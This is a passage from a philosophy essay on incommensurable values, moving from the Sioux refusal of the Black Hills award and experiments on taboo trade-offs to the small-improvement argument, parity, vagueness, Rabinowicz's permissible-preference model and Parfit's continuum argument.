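The tribes say that the land was never for sale and that taking the money would amount to selling it (PBS, 2011). Ross Swimmer, a former federal trustee for American Indians, said: "They didn't want the money. They wanted the Black Hills." In Goodin's terms, the award offers ends-displacing compensation. It could pay for houses, clinics and schools, but the tribal attorney Mario Gonzalez describes the Black Hills as the spiritual centre of the Sioux people, which none of these can replace. Returning land would come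 much closer to replacing what they lost. In June 2026, all nine tribal nations in South Dakota voted to develop legislation for the return of federal land in the Black Hills (Perez, 2026, *Tribal Nations in South Dakota push forward Black Hills proposal*). Supporters also hope to protect the region from mining and water pollution (Rooney, 2026, *Tribes working to get Black Hills land returned*).

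The tribes could refuse the award without judging that the Black Hills and $1.3 billion are incommensurable. They were choosing between taking the money, which might weaken their claim to the land, and refusing it to keep pressing that claim, not between the money and the land itself. Someone who thought the money would greatly improve life on the reservations might still refuse it in the hope of recovering the land. Someone else might refuse because the sum was too small, or because accepting it would seem to excuse the taking.

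Not all Sioux agree about the money, either. In 2009, 19 members of eight tribes sued to have it distributed, and a court dismissed the case in 2011 (Red Lodge, 2011). Other Lakota have spent money to regain sacred land. In 2024 the Cheyenne River Youth Project bought a tract beside Bear Butte, one of the Lakota's most sacred places (Fortune, 2024). Paying for such land while refusing to sell it is the pattern Chang describes for friendship and money. It suggests that the land matters more than the money, not that the two can't be ranked.

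### Experiments on offers of money

In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), Philip Tetlock and colleagues asked participants to judge a hospital administrator who had to decide whether to spend $1 million on saving a child's life or keep it for the hospital's other needs. In another version, he could save only one of two children. Participants thought better of him if he deliberated for a long time over which child to save, but worse of him if he did so over whether to spend the money, even if he chose to save the child.

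In that last case the child lived whether the administrator decided quickly or slowly, so the participants can't have been judging only the outcome. They seem to have objected to his treating the question as open. Yet although the comparison outraged them, they plainly ranked the child's life above the million dollars.

In *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict* (2007), Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues surveyed 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students about their reactions to hypothetical peace deals. In each deal, the participant's own side gave up something important, such as land or the refugees' right of return. Some versions added a material incentive, and others added a symbolic concession in which the opposing side gave up something it held sacred. Among participants who regarded the issue as sacred, the material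 incentive increased anger and support for violence, while the symbolic concession reduced them.

The incentive added a benefit and left the other terms unchanged, so it could not have made the deal worse if these participants had been comparing only the material results. But it made their concession look like a sale. The other side's symbolic concession brought them no money, but it showed that the other side was also giving up something it cherished. The experiment is good evidence that the meaning of an exchange can matter more to people than what they would gain from it. It does not show how they would rank the outcomes if nobody had offered them a bargain.

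People who say they would never trade a value may also mean less than they say. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (2000), Jonathan Baron and Sarah Leshner studied values that people claim they would not trade for any benefit. Participants often accepted trade-offs when the harm to the value was small or unlikely enough, or after they had tried to think of counterexamples. Someone who sincerely says that no benefit could justify destroying a forest, for instance, may be considering only the cases that come to mind first, and not a tiny risk to a few trees in exchange for a cure for a deadly disease.

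Suppose everyone in the world with two goods would refuse to sell their friendships for any amount of knowledge. This would be good evidence that they regard such a sale as a betrayal. But if the friendships ended through nobody's choice and knowledge then grew to 1,000 units, nobody would have sold anything, so we would have to compare the two worlds themselves to find out whether (0, 1,000) was better than (10, 10), worse, or neither.

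## Testing two options with a small improvement

Suppose someone compares (10, 10) with (5, 25), a world that has lost half its friendship and gained 15 units of knowledge, and finds neither better. She can't yet conclude that the two worlds are incommensurable, because they might be equally good. Philosophers use the small-improvement argument to rule out equality. If two options are equally good, the slightest improvement to one should make it better than the other, just as adding a spoonful of flour to one of two equally heavy bags makes it heavier than the other. If the improvement doesn't make that option better than the other, the two were not equally good.

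### Raz's two careers

Joseph Raz imagined a person who could succeed equally well as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, where neither career seems better. If the legal career then paid slightly more, say ten dollars a year, it would be better than the original legal career, but it would hardly seem better than the musical one. Yet it would have to be better than the musical career if law and music had been equally good before the raise.

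Call the legal career A, the same career with the raise A+, and the musical career B. The argument then runs:

1. A is not better than B, and B is not better than A.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. So A and B are not equally good.

Line 4 follows because if A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B. Since A+ is better than A, it would be better than B, which contradicts line 3. Lines 1 and 4 together imply that A and B are incommensurable.

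The same test works for the world with two goods. If one unit of friendship were worth exactly three units of knowledge, (5, 25) would be as good as (10, 10), and (5, 26) would be better than (10, 10). Someone who thinks that neither (5, 25) nor (10, 10) is better, and that adding one unit of knowledge to (5, 25) would not change this, must deny that the two are equally good.

Raz treated this insensitivity to improvement as the mark of incommensurability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a similar argument about preferences is older. Leonard Savage hinted at it in 1954, R. Duncan Luce presented a version in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa, and Ronald de Sousa discussed it in 1974. Raz, Derek Parfit and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong all applied it to value in the 1980s.

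Few philosophers dispute that line 4 follows from lines 1–3. The disagreement is about whether lines 1 and 3 are ever both true and, if so, how the two options are related.

### Incomparability

Raz concluded that the two careers cannot be compared in overall value. One reason to agree is that the careers are good in different ways, and nothing seems to fix how much each way counts. In *The case for comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022) reject Raz's conclusion but find the same reasoning well outside ethics. For example, the economist John Maynard Keynes considered three sets of experiments, each supporting a different generalisation. One set contained more experiments, another varied the conditions more carefully, and the third supported a wider generalisation. Keynes thought there was no answer to which generalisation was the most probable. The philosopher Hans Kamp asked whether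 Smith is cleverer than Jones if Smith is less quick-witted but much better at mathematical problems. We count both abilities as signs of cleverness, but we have no rule for weighing them against each other.

But a difference in kind is not enough to prevent comparison, as the example of Mozart and the hopeless painter showed. Carlson (2003) suggests that a very successful career as a stuntman might be decidedly better for someone than a very poor career as a philosopher, and that a very successful career as a philosopher might be decidedly better than a very poor one as a stuntman. Perhaps careers of different kinds are incomparable only when they are about equally successful, each of its kind, which Carlson calls partial incomparability. But then Raz needs to explain why comparison fails in just those cases, since careers in law and music differ in kind however well they go.

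If (5, 25) and (10, 10) are incomparable, the additional knowledge has not compensated overall for the lost friendship, but the world is no worse than it was. The same might be true of the town that built a concert hall.

### Parity

Ruth Chang thinks Raz moved too quickly from "not better, worse or equally good" to "incomparable". In *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, she imagines a community whose members believe that if two things are comparable, one must be better. A woman from this community goes fishing and meets a man from across the river, who remarks that their two fish are equally good. The remark baffles her, since she thinks that if neither fish is better, they can't be compared. The man asks her to imagine an exact duplicate of her own fish. Surely the fish and its duplicate are comparable, though neither is better. The woman has overlooked the relation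 of being equally good, and Chang believes that philosophers who recognise only three relations have overlooked a fourth, which she calls parity.

Chang's *chaining argument* is supposed to show that two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good. Mozart and Michelangelo seem to pass the small-improvement test with respect to creativity, so neither is more creative and they are not equally creative. Chang imagines a series of sculptors, starting with Michelangelo, in which each is slightly less creative than the one before. The last is so bad that he is clearly less creative than Mozart, and therefore comparable with him. Chang then works back up the series. She thinks that when two things are as different as a composer and a sculptor, a small change in one respect can't make them incomparable if they were comparable before. So the second-worst sculptor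 is also comparable with Mozart, and so is each sculptor up to Michelangelo. Since Michelangelo is neither more nor less creative than Mozart, and they are not equally creative, she concludes that they must be on a par.

Luke Elson objects that Chang's chaining argument is a sorites, a kind of puzzle in which repeating a seemingly harmless step leads to a false conclusion. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap of sand into something that isn't a heap, but if it never did, a single grain would be a heap. Chang's argument also repeats a small step that seems harmless each time. Similarly, a tiny improvement never seems to turn a sculptor who is less creative than Mozart into one who isn't. If it never did, we could start with the worst sculptor and conclude that Michelangelo is less creative than Mozart, which Chang rejects. She needs a reason to trust the step about comparability but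 not this one. Without such a reason, the chaining argument doesn't establish parity, though parity may still be possible.

Chang also argues more simply that Mozart and Michelangelo are both creative geniuses, which puts them at a similar level of creativity, so it is odd to insist that their creativity can't be compared. She explains parity by asking whether there is a difference in value between two things and whether it favours one of them. If one is better, the difference favours it. If they are equally good, the difference is zero. If they are on a par, there is a difference, but it favours neither. If they are incomparable, there is no difference in value, not even a difference of zero. Wlodek Rabinowicz has shown how to model parity in terms of permissible preferences.

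A fourth relation might make "at least as good as" intransitive, so that it could hold between a first option and a second, and between the second and a third, but not between the first and the third. Suppose that we count options on a par as at least as good as each other. Then the legal career is at least as good as the musical one, and the musical one is at least as good as the legal career with the raise. But the original legal career is not at least as good as the same career with the raise. Hsieh (2007), in *Is incomparability a problem for anyone?*, observes that many would find this intransitivity unacceptable, and argues that people who want to base choices on comparisons don't have to accept it. An easy way to avoid it is to say that one option is at least as good as another only if it is better or they are equally good.

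On that usage, if (5, 25) and (10, 10) are on a par, the extra knowledge does not fully compensate for the lost friendship. But options on a par are typically similar in value. If (10, 10) is a splendid world, (5, 25) is probably splendid too, contrary to line 4 of the original argument.

### Rough equality

Parfit imagined two poets and a novelist competing for a literary prize. Suppose that the Novelist is neither better nor worse than the First Poet, and that the Second Poet slightly surpasses the First. If the First Poet and the Novelist were exactly equal, the Second Poet would have to be better than the Novelist. Parfit thought we need not accept that conclusion, because the First Poet and the Novelist might be only *roughly* equal. James Griffin made a similar suggestion.

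Parfit later described roughly equal options as "imprecisely" equally good, which does not mean that the difference between them is small or that the choice hardly matters. He denied that the imprecision comes from vague concepts or a lack of knowledge. Even if we knew everything about the writers, he thought, the truth about how they compare would still be imprecise. The view is attractive because it explains the test without adding an unfamiliar relation. Better, worse and equal remain the only possibilities, but each can hold precisely or imprecisely.

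Chang accepts that one thing can be better than another by an imprecise margin, but she denies that imprecise equality is a kind of equality. She seems to be right. If two things are each equal to a third, they are equal to each other. But both poets are imprecisely equal to the Novelist, even though one poet is better than the other. Imprecise equality therefore lacks one of the most basic features of equality, and Chang concludes that Parfit should call it parity.

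If Parfit is right, no amount of knowledge exactly makes up for the loss of five units of friendship, but several amounts may do so imprecisely. Whether (5, 25) then counts as overall compensation depends on whether "at least as good" includes imprecise equality. Two people could disagree about this while agreeing completely about how good the two worlds are.

### Vagueness

John Broome thinks that "better than" has borderline cases, as "bald" does, and that these explain the small-improvement argument. A man with a few wisps of hair may be neither definitely bald nor definitely not bald, and counting his hairs would not help, because "bald" has no sharp boundary. In his chapter in Andersson and Herlitz's edited collection, Broome distinguishes two claims. One is that neither option is *definitely* better and they are not *definitely* equally good, which would be true if the comparison were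 vague. The other is that it is definitely true that neither option is better and that they are not equally good. Only the second claim means that the options are incommensurable in the sense defined earlier.

We can illustrate Broome's view by supposing that the word "better" leaves open exactly how much friendship is worth. On some acceptable ways of making "better" precise, one unit of friendship is worth two units of knowledge, and on others it is worth three or four. The change from (10, 10) to (5, 25) takes away five units of friendship and adds 15 of knowledge.

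| One unit of friendship is worth | (5, 25) compared with (10, 10) | (5, 26) compared with (10, 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 units of knowledge | better by 5 | better by 6 |
| 3 units of knowledge | equally good | better by 1 |
| 4 units of knowledge | worse by 5 | worse by 4 |

In every row, one world is better or they are equally good. But no verdict on (5, 25) holds in every row, so none is definitely true, and adding one unit of knowledge does not change this. Someone comparing these worlds may therefore say that neither is better, and that a small gain makes no difference, when she is entitled to say only that neither is *definitely* better. The test would then give the same result as it would for incommensurable worlds, although these are not incommensurable.

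So far, vagueness is only an alternative explanation, but Broome once argued that it rules out any other. His argument depended on the *collapsing principle*, which, applied to value, holds that if it is definitely false that X is better than Y, but not definitely false that Y is better than X, then Y is definitely better than X. The idea is that Y must be better, since we can rule out that X is better but can't rule out that Y is.

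Suppose we keep adding knowledge to a world with five units of friendship, and some worlds in the middle of the series are definitely neither better nor worse than (10, 10), nor equally good. It would be surprising if this middle zone had a sharp upper boundary. There should be a world just above it, perhaps (5, 31), that is definitely not worse than (10, 10), though it is indeterminate whether it is better. The collapsing principle implies that this world is definitely better. So if the principle is true, the zone can't have a vague boundary. Since such boundaries surely are vague, Broome inferred that there is no such zone.

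The principle has counterexamples, however, and Broome now accepts one that Elson devised about his own holidays. Elson prefers any large country to any country that isn't large, and cares about nothing else. China is definitely large, Ireland is definitely not, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is definitely not better than France as a destination, but France might be better than Ireland. The collapsing principle then implies that France is definitely better, which would require it to be definitely large. Comparing France with China in the same way shows that France is definitely not large, so the principle leads to a contradiction.

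Dorr and colleagues give a counterexample about weight. Suppose a sculptor is soldering a bronze crown onto a statue, and it is not yet definite whether the crown is part of the statue. The original bronze is definitely not heavier than the statue, and it is indefinite whether the statue is heavier than the original bronze. The principle implies that the statue is definitely heavier, so it must already include some of the crown. Similarly, the original bronze and the crown together are definitely not lighter than the statue, and it is indefinite whether they are heavier. The principle implies that they are definitely heavier, so the statue cannot include all of the crown. Only part of the crown would then belong to the statue, which is absurd.

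Broome replies that Elson's example is contrived and that the principle may hold in ordinary cases. He also argues from gradation. As knowledge increases from (5, 21) to (5, 29), the world seems to come steadily closer to being better than (10, 10). Vagueness explains this, because (5, 29) is better on more of the acceptable ways of making "better" precise. If both worlds were definitely neither better nor worse than (10, 10), it would be harder to say in what sense (5, 29) was closer. This is a good reason to think that vagueness is involved, but not that it is the only thing involved. Rabinowicz, in *Incommensurability and Vagueness* (2009), doubts that vagueness rules out incommensurability and offers a formal model that includes both.

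Chang argues that the careers don't feel like a borderline case. If a man is borderline bald, we may call him bald or not, and two people who choose differently don't really disagree. People who differ over whether law or music is the better career do seem to really disagree, and an arbitrary decision would not settle the matter. Dorr and colleagues reply that the same is true of cases that are certainly vague. Suppose that careers improve in tiny steps from dreadful to excellent. At each step, we are inclined to deny that one career is good while the one just below it is not. If all these denials were true, the excellent career would be good only if the dreadful one was too. So "good career" must be vague, yet people can disagree in earnest about which careers are good. This reply seems convincing, and it leaves Chang without a clear sign that distinguishes parity from vagueness.

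If the comparison is vague, it may be indeterminate whether 15 units of knowledge make up for the lost friendship. It is then neither definitely true nor definitely false that they do. Someone who uses this case to show that losses go uncompensated needs it to be true that the knowledge does not make up for the friendship.

### Ignorance

Perhaps one career is better and we just can't tell which. Suppose two women of similar height stand on distant hills. You can't see who is taller, and you still can't if one of them puts on slightly thicker socks, but you wouldn't conclude that their heights are incommensurable. A person who can't choose between law and music may be in the same position, which would explain why an extra ten dollars for one career doesn't help her decide. This accounts for everything people say about the careers without assuming anything unusual about value.

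The ignorance view is less convincing when people already know a great deal about the options. Andersson and Herlitz point out that studying the options and asking friends or experts would not tell us whether music is a higher art than sculpture. We know that a tape measure would settle the comparison between the two women. With the careers, a person could know the salary, hours and pleasures of each and still not see what further fact would make one better. A defender of the ignorance view can answer that the facts may be out of our reach, but it would help to know what kind of facts they are.

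If ignorance is the correct explanation, there is always a definite answer to whether a gain makes up for a loss. People could still get it wrong, by mourning a change that improved the world or welcoming one that made it worse.

### Complete comparability

Dorr and colleagues argue that incommensurability is impossible, based on the logic of comparative words such as "better", "healthier" and "funnier". They hold that if each of two things is at least as good as itself, then one must be at least as good as the other. The condition excludes senseless comparisons, such as whether the number four is tastier than the colour blue.

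Part of their evidence is how we ordinarily reason. If you hear that the soup isn't as good as the salad, you infer that the salad is better. If soup and salad could be incommensurable, this inference would be a mistake, because the soup could fail to be as good as the salad without the salad being better. We don't make the same inference with relations that may hold in neither direction. A carburettor is not part of a computer, but nobody concludes that the computer is part of the carburettor.

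Another argument begins with a principle they call Strong Monotonicity: if one thing is good and another isn't, the good one is better. Imagine a long series of careers as a clarinettist, each paying ten dollars more than the last and otherwise the same. If the small-improvement argument works for one pair of neighbours, it should work for all of them. For every pair, there should be some legal career that is neither better nor worse than either of the two and not equally good. But somewhere in the series, a career that isn't good comes just before one that is. Consider the legal career that is supposed to be incommensurable with both:

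- If the legal career is good, it is better than the musical career that isn't good.
- If the legal career isn't good, the better-paid musical career is better than it.

Either way, the legal career is not incommensurable with both. A believer in incommensurability could reply that the argument fails only at the line between good and not good. But Strong Monotonicity has equally plausible versions for "very good", "extremely good" and so on, and each adds another exception. It would be odd if incommensurability disappeared at exactly the boundaries our words happen to mark.

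Critics might suspect that Strong Monotonicity seems true only because we think of clearly good careers and clearly bad ones. Dorr and colleagues answer that similar general claims sound just as obvious, such as the claim that any healthy person is healthier than anyone who isn't. In their reply, *In defense of value incomparability* (2025), Carlson and Risberg reject the arguments from Strong Monotonicity and defend the possibility that some goods are incomparable.

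One can also doubt how much the logic of a word reveals about value. Logicians call one proposition stronger than another when it entails the other, and in many pairs neither proposition entails the other. Dorr and colleagues treat this as a special, stipulated use of "stronger". But entailment exists whatever we call it, and someone could hold that value also leaves some pairs unordered and that the ordinary word "better" misleads us about this. A defender of this reply would still have to explain how "better" came to fit value so badly.

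The paper suggests two ways the small-improvement argument may go wrong. First, when people say "neither is better", they often mean that neither is definitely better. Second, we use "equally good" loosely. The chair of a hiring committee may say that two candidates have equally good CVs, and it would be pedantic to object that adding one more term of teaching to either CV would then have to make it the better one. On this account, we ignore small differences when we compare law with music, and start to notice them when we compare the two salaries. Each line of the argument sounds true when we consider it, but the lines are never all true at once. The suggestion about loose talk is the weaker of the two, because someone who knows about the ten dollars from the start, and keeps it in mind throughout, may still find every line plausible.

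*A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion without relying on language. Suppose lives in law and music are incommensurable, and a coin toss will decide which life Ann and Ben each get. In the *matching* lottery, both become lawyers on heads and musicians on tails. In the *mixed* lottery, Ann becomes a lawyer and Ben a musician on heads, and the reverse happens on tails. Each person has the same chance of each career in both lotteries. Now suppose the mixed lottery also makes Ann's life go slightly better however the coin lands. The mixed lottery is then better for Ann and no worse for Ben, so it seems better overall.

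But every possible outcome of the mixed lottery differs from every possible outcome of the matching lottery in that one person has a life in law instead of music, or the reverse. If small improvements don't settle such comparisons, no outcome of the improved mixed lottery is better than any outcome of the matching one. It is hard to see how a lottery can be better if none of its outcomes is. A believer in incommensurability has to accept that it can, or deny that improving Ann's prospects at no cost to Ben makes the lottery better.

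The same problem arises for parity, since two options on a par can remain so when one is slightly improved. It does not arise if the comparison between law and music is vague. However we make "better" precise, either law is at least as good as music or the reverse is true, and some outcome of the improved mixed lottery is then better than some outcome of the matching one. This is an advantage of vagueness over incomparability and parity, but not a decisive one, because principles about lotteries are also controversial.

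If comparability is complete, (5, 25) is either at least as good as (10, 10) or worse. If it is at least as good, the gain has compensated for the loss. Dorr and colleagues combine this view with vagueness, so they can hold that it is sometimes indeterminate which of the two is true. A definite verdict is guaranteed only if nothing about the comparison is vague.

### The size of the improvement

Ten million dollars might make law better than music even though ten dollars does not. The small-improvement argument does not settle this, because line 3 concerns only a small gain. Suppose that the worlds from (5, 20) to (5, 30) are neither better nor worse than (10, 10). Starting from (5, 25), one more unit of knowledge leaves us inside this range, while six more take us to a world that is better than (10, 10). If the range instead has no upper end, the incommensurability is persistent, and one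 more unit still leaves us inside it. The test gives the same result in both cases, although a modest further gain would make up for the loss in the first and no gain could in the second. To tell them apart, we need to consider much larger gains, as *Incomparability and the Huge Improvement Arguments* does for options in general.

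## Whether a large enough gain ever settles the comparison

In *How to Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion* (2022), Chang grants that a big enough rise in salary can settle the choice between two careers that were on a par. She thinks people who believe in incomparability should allow something similar. A mediocre musician and a mediocre physicist may be incomparable in creativity, but if the physicist becomes as creative as Einstein, she is more creative than the musician.

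Whether friendship and knowledge behave like this depends on what makes options incommensurable in the first place.

### Permissible preferences

Wlodek Rabinowicz's model of value relations gives an exact answer. It rests on the fitting-attitude analysis of value, which explains what is good by the attitudes people ought to have. On this analysis, one option is better than another if people ought to prefer it, and two options are equally good if people ought to be indifferent between them (Hájek and Rabinowicz 2021, *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*). Often the reasons make more than one preference permissible. A preference is permissible unless people ought not to have it.

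Each permissible preference belongs to a ranking of the options, and the relations of value depend on how far these rankings agree:

- A is *better* than B if every permissible ranking puts A above B.
- A and B are *equally good* if every permissible ranking puts them level.
- A and B are *incommensurable* if the permissible rankings disagree about them.
- A and B are *on a par* if some permissible ranking puts A above B and another puts B above A.
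- A and B are *incomparable* if no permissible ranking places them relative to each other at all.

Rankings diverge because options do well in different respects and nothing fixes how much each respect counts. Hájek and Rabinowicz ask whether Einstein or Bach was the greater genius. One person may give more weight to science and another to music without either being mistaken. Favouring Einstein is a little easier if Chopin replaces Bach, and easier still if Schumann does. If the musician is Salieri, known from *Amadeus* as a mediocre composer, no permissible ranking favours him over Einstein.

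The model also fits Raz's example of the two careers. Every permissible ranking puts the legal career with the raise above the same career without it, but some rankings still put the music career above both.

Dorr and colleagues would object that the ordinary word "better" does not allow incommensurability. Hájek and Rabinowicz answer that their "better" may be a technical term, which they need for its usefulness in theory. They add that a natural language could easily contain a comparative that allows incommensurability. In an imaginary society, people might "stand higher" than their descendants, and stand equally high only if they have the same ancestors. Two cousins would then stand neither higher, lower nor equally high, without any vagueness. The example shows that some comparatives allow incommensurability, but not that "better" is one of them.

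### When enough is enough

To illustrate the model, suppose that each permissible ranking values a world with x units of friendship and y units of knowledge at wx + (1 − w)y, where w is the weight given to friendship and can be anything from 1/3 to 2/3. One unit of friendship is then worth between half a unit and two units of knowledge, depending on the ranking. The numbers are invented, and the model does not require rankings to take this simple form.

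The world starts at (10, 10), which has a value of 10 on every ranking. It then loses all its friendship and gains g units of knowledge, moving to (0, 10 + g), which has a value of (1 − w)(10 + g). The two values are equal when g = 10w/(1 − w). The required gain is 5 at the lowest permissible weight on friendship and 20 at the highest.

| Gain in knowledge | Value if w = 1/3 | Value if w = 1/2 | Value if w = 2/3 | Compared with (10, 10) |
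|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9.3 | 7 | 4.7 | worse |
| 10 | 13.3 | 10 | 6.7 | incommensurable |
| 19 | 19.3 | 14.5 | 9.7 | incommensurable |
| 21 | 20.7 | 15.5 | 10.3 | better |

If the gain is below 5, every permissible ranking puts the new world lower. Between 5 and 20, some rankings put it higher and others put it lower, so the worlds are incommensurable. They are also incommensurable at exactly 5 and exactly 20, because one ranking puts them level and the rest do not. Above 20, every ranking puts the new world higher.

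Nobody in this example can say how much knowledge a friendship is worth, because no single weight is the correct one. Yet (0, 31) is better than (10, 10), so the gain in knowledge compensates overall for the loss of every friendship in the world. People may still rightly regret that loss. But line 2 of the original argument, that the goods are incommensurable, can be true here while line 3 is false, unless line 3 means only that nothing replaces what was lost.

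### When no gain is enough

Now suppose the permissible weights run from 1/3 to 1. Someone who gives friendship a weight of 0.9 will think the new world better only if the gain exceeds 90. At 0.99, the gain has to exceed 990. At 1, knowledge counts for nothing, so no gain is enough. Therefore no g makes every permissible ranking put the new world higher. This remains true if we exclude 1 itself but let w come as close to 1 as we like. Each person would then accept some gain as sufficient, but no single gain would be sufficient for everyone.

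Rabinowicz calls incommensurability *persistent* when it continues no matter how much we increase the quantity of one good. In the example, it begins at a gain of 5 and never ends. If persistent incommensurability exists, it is the best support that incommensurability can give to the idea that no gain, however large, makes up for a loss.

Yet even here the new world is worse only while the gain is below 5. Once the gain reaches 5, at least one permissible ranking no longer puts the new world lower. At (0, 1,000,000), someone who gives friendship a weight of 1/3 values the new world at about 667,000 and the old one at 10, and makes no mistake. Persistent incommensurability means that the world without friendship is *never better*, but line 4 requires it to be *always very much worse*, which would be true only if every permissible ranking put it far lower.

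### Parfit's continuum argument

Philosophers introduced persistent incommensurability to address a puzzle about population size, not to describe friendship and knowledge. In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Parfit (2016) looks for ways to avoid the claim that some vast population of people with lives barely worth living would be better than a large population of people with excellent lives. He called this claim the Repugnant Conclusion.

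His continuum argument seems to lead to it. In world A, many people have excellent lives. In world B, their lives are slightly worse, but there are far more people, and B seems better than A. The same change turns B into world C, which seems better than B. After enough steps we reach world Z, where an enormous number of people have lives barely worth living. If each world is better than the one before, and "better than" is transitive, then Z is better than A.

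Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels respond to arguments of this kind by denying that "better than" is transitive. Handfield (2013), in *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, warns that their view very likely has sceptical implications for practical reason, and proposes instead that some options are incommensurate. Parfit himself similarly suggests that some neighbouring worlds are imprecisely equal, so the later one isn't better and the chain of comparisons breaks.

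Handfield showed that a single break in the chain would not be enough. Suppose that A is better than Z, and that every step from A to Z is an improvement except one in the middle, between P and Q, which are incommensurable. Then P is better than A, and Z is better than Q. Since A is better than Z, it follows by transitivity that P is better than Q, which contradicts their incommensurability. With two or more breaks, this contradiction does not arise.

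Parfit was inclined to put a break at every step because he thought no gain in numbers ever outweighs a slight loss in quality. Hájek and Rabinowicz find this needlessly radical. It would mean that adding millions of excellent lives could not make up for taking one second of pleasure from each person.

To stop the continuum argument, the breaks must also be of an unusual kind, in which the later population remains incommensurable with the earlier one however many people it contains. Suppose P contains a million people, Q contains two million whose lives are slightly less good, and the two are incommensurable. If four million people at Q's level would be better than P, a defender of the argument can put that larger population in Q's place, enlarge the later populations to match, and carry on down to Z.

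### The price of persistence

Handfield and Rabinowicz (2018), in *Incommensurability and vagueness in spectrum arguments*, discuss a series of pains, each slightly milder but longer than the one before. Each pain seems worse than the one before it, yet the last seems far better than the first. If the explanation is that some neighbouring pains are incommensurable, they would have to remain so however long the milder one lasted. Handfield and Rabinowicz call this radical incommensurability and regard it as a significant drawback. People who appeal to vagueness instead face the same difficulty, because it would have to stay indeterminate which of two neighbouring pains is worse, however long the milder one lasted.

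Chang compares a world of a thousand people with a world of a googol people (1 followed by a hundred zeros) whose lives are only slightly less good. She finds it hard to believe that the two worlds are incomparable. In ordinary cases of incommensurability, such as the two careers, nobody expects the options to remain incommensurable after one of them improves on that scale.

Rabinowicz (2022), in *Can Parfit's Appeal to Incommensurabilities Block the Continuum Argument*, defends the view that two populations can remain incommensurable however large one of them grows. He concedes that such persistence is highly atypical, but he thinks we can explain it as parity, since it may remain permissible to prefer either population.

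His paper with Hájek gives an example of how this could happen, in which four populations spend their lives listening to music. The first listens to Bach, a larger one to Strauss, a still larger one to the saxophonist Kenny G, and a huge one to the local army band. Everyone agrees that the music gets worse at each step, and that more listeners can make up for a slight decline. They also agree that at some point music becomes muzak, and that no number of extra listeners can make up for that. But people may permissibly disagree about where that point is.

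| Where music turns into muzak | Populations from best to worst |
|---|---|
| between Kenny G and the army band | Kenny G, Strauss, Bach, army band |
| between Strauss and Kenny G | Strauss, Bach, army band, Kenny G |
| between Bach and Strauss | Bach, army band, Kenny G, Strauss |

Two of the three rankings put each population above the one before it, but the third does not, so neighbouring populations are incommensurable. They remain so however large the later population grows, because one ranking still counts the step as a drop to muzak. Yet all three rankings put the people who listen to Bach above those who listen to the army band.

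Hájek and Rabinowicz also mention a threshold closer to the subject of friendship. As people become less and less connected with others, there may come a point at which they can no longer flourish. In the world with two goods, suppose that people may permissibly place this point anywhere from 1 to 4 units of friendship, and that enough knowledge makes up for any loss that stays above it. There are then three possibilities:

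- At 5 units of friendship, the world is still above everyone's threshold, so enough knowledge makes it better than (10, 10).
- At 2 units, it is above some thresholds and below others, so beyond a certain gain it is persistently incommensurable with (10, 10).
- At 0 units, it is below everyone's threshold, so it is worse than (10, 10) whatever it gains.

Only the last case would help a defender of line 3, but the two worlds in it are not incommensurable. The friendless world is worse because all the permissible rankings place enough friendship above any amount of knowledge. The rankings differ in where they place the threshold, but this affects only the cases in between.

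Thresholds are hard to avoid. Any complete and transitive ranking that puts Z below A must put some world below the one before it, since otherwise Z would rank at least as high as A. If every population is already as large as it needs to be, that world can rank lower only because no number of people at its level would be enough to match the previous world. We could allow gaps in the ranking instead, but we would then have to explain them. Hájek and Rabinowicz suspect that a person whose ranking has such gaps is undecided between complete rankings, each with its own threshold.

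Rabinowicz concludes that persistence also requires Parfit to give up what he called the Simple View. On this view, each additional life worth living makes the world better in one way, and this value doesn't diminish as more people are added, so it has no upper limit.

Chang worries that the model must permit too wide a range of weights. If some permissible rankings give one good so much weight that no amount of the other can make up for losing it, the same rankings will be permissible in comparisons that seemed easy. The running example supports her worry. If w can be as high as 1, even (9.99, 1,000,000) is not better than (10, 10), because (10, 10) is better for someone who cares only about friendship. Hardly anyone would accept that a million units of knowledge can't make up for losing a hundredth of a unit of friendship.

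Rankings with thresholds mostly avoid this objection. If the permissible thresholds lie between 1 and 4 units, everyone can agree that a fall from 10 units to 9.99 is easy to make up for. But a very small loss, say from 3.01 units to 2.99, can still cross somebody's threshold, and on that person's ranking no amount of knowledge would make up for it. A believer in persistence has to say that someone could reasonably hold this view.

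### Degrees of commensurability

Parfit's answer doesn't explain why Q seems better than P if the two are incommensurable. When people compare Einstein with Bach, they hesitate or lean different ways, but in the continuum argument almost everyone leans the same way at every step.

Hájek and Rabinowicz explain this by letting commensurability come in degrees. If nearly all permissible rankings put Q above P, then Q is *almost better* than P, and people easily mistake this for being better. In the example about music, two rankings out of three favour each step. Longer series give larger majorities, because a series of n populations needs n − 1 rankings, and all but one of them favour each step. With 101 populations, 99 rankings out of 100 favour each step, yet all 100 put the first population above the last. "Almost better" is therefore not transitive, and a series of steps to something almost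 better can end in something worse.

The structure resembles Condorcet's voting paradox, in which majorities prefer one candidate to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first, although no individual voter's preferences form a cycle. Hájek and Rabinowicz suggest thinking of the permissible rankings as members of a jury. They allow some members to count for more than others, since some permissible ways of balancing the goods may be more reasonable than others.

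We can describe by degrees how a world that has lost its friendship improves as it gains knowledge. If w lies between 1/3 and 2/3 and we count all these weights equally, a gain of 6 puts the new world above (10, 10) on one-eighth of the permissible rankings. A gain of 10 puts it higher on half of them, a gain of 15 on four-fifths, and a gain of 19 on about 97 percent. This greatly weakens Broome's argument from gradation, because a world can come closer to being better than (10, 10), by ranking above it on more of the permissible rankings, while the two are still incommensurable.

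When w can be as high as 1, the share of rankings that favor the friendless world keeps rising with the gain, from 85 percent at a gain of 90 to 98.5 percent at a gain of 990, but never reaches 100 percent. The friendless world therefore becomes almost better than the original one, but never simply better. Persistent incommensurability is then only a weak reason to dread such a world, at least if the rankings deserve equal weight.

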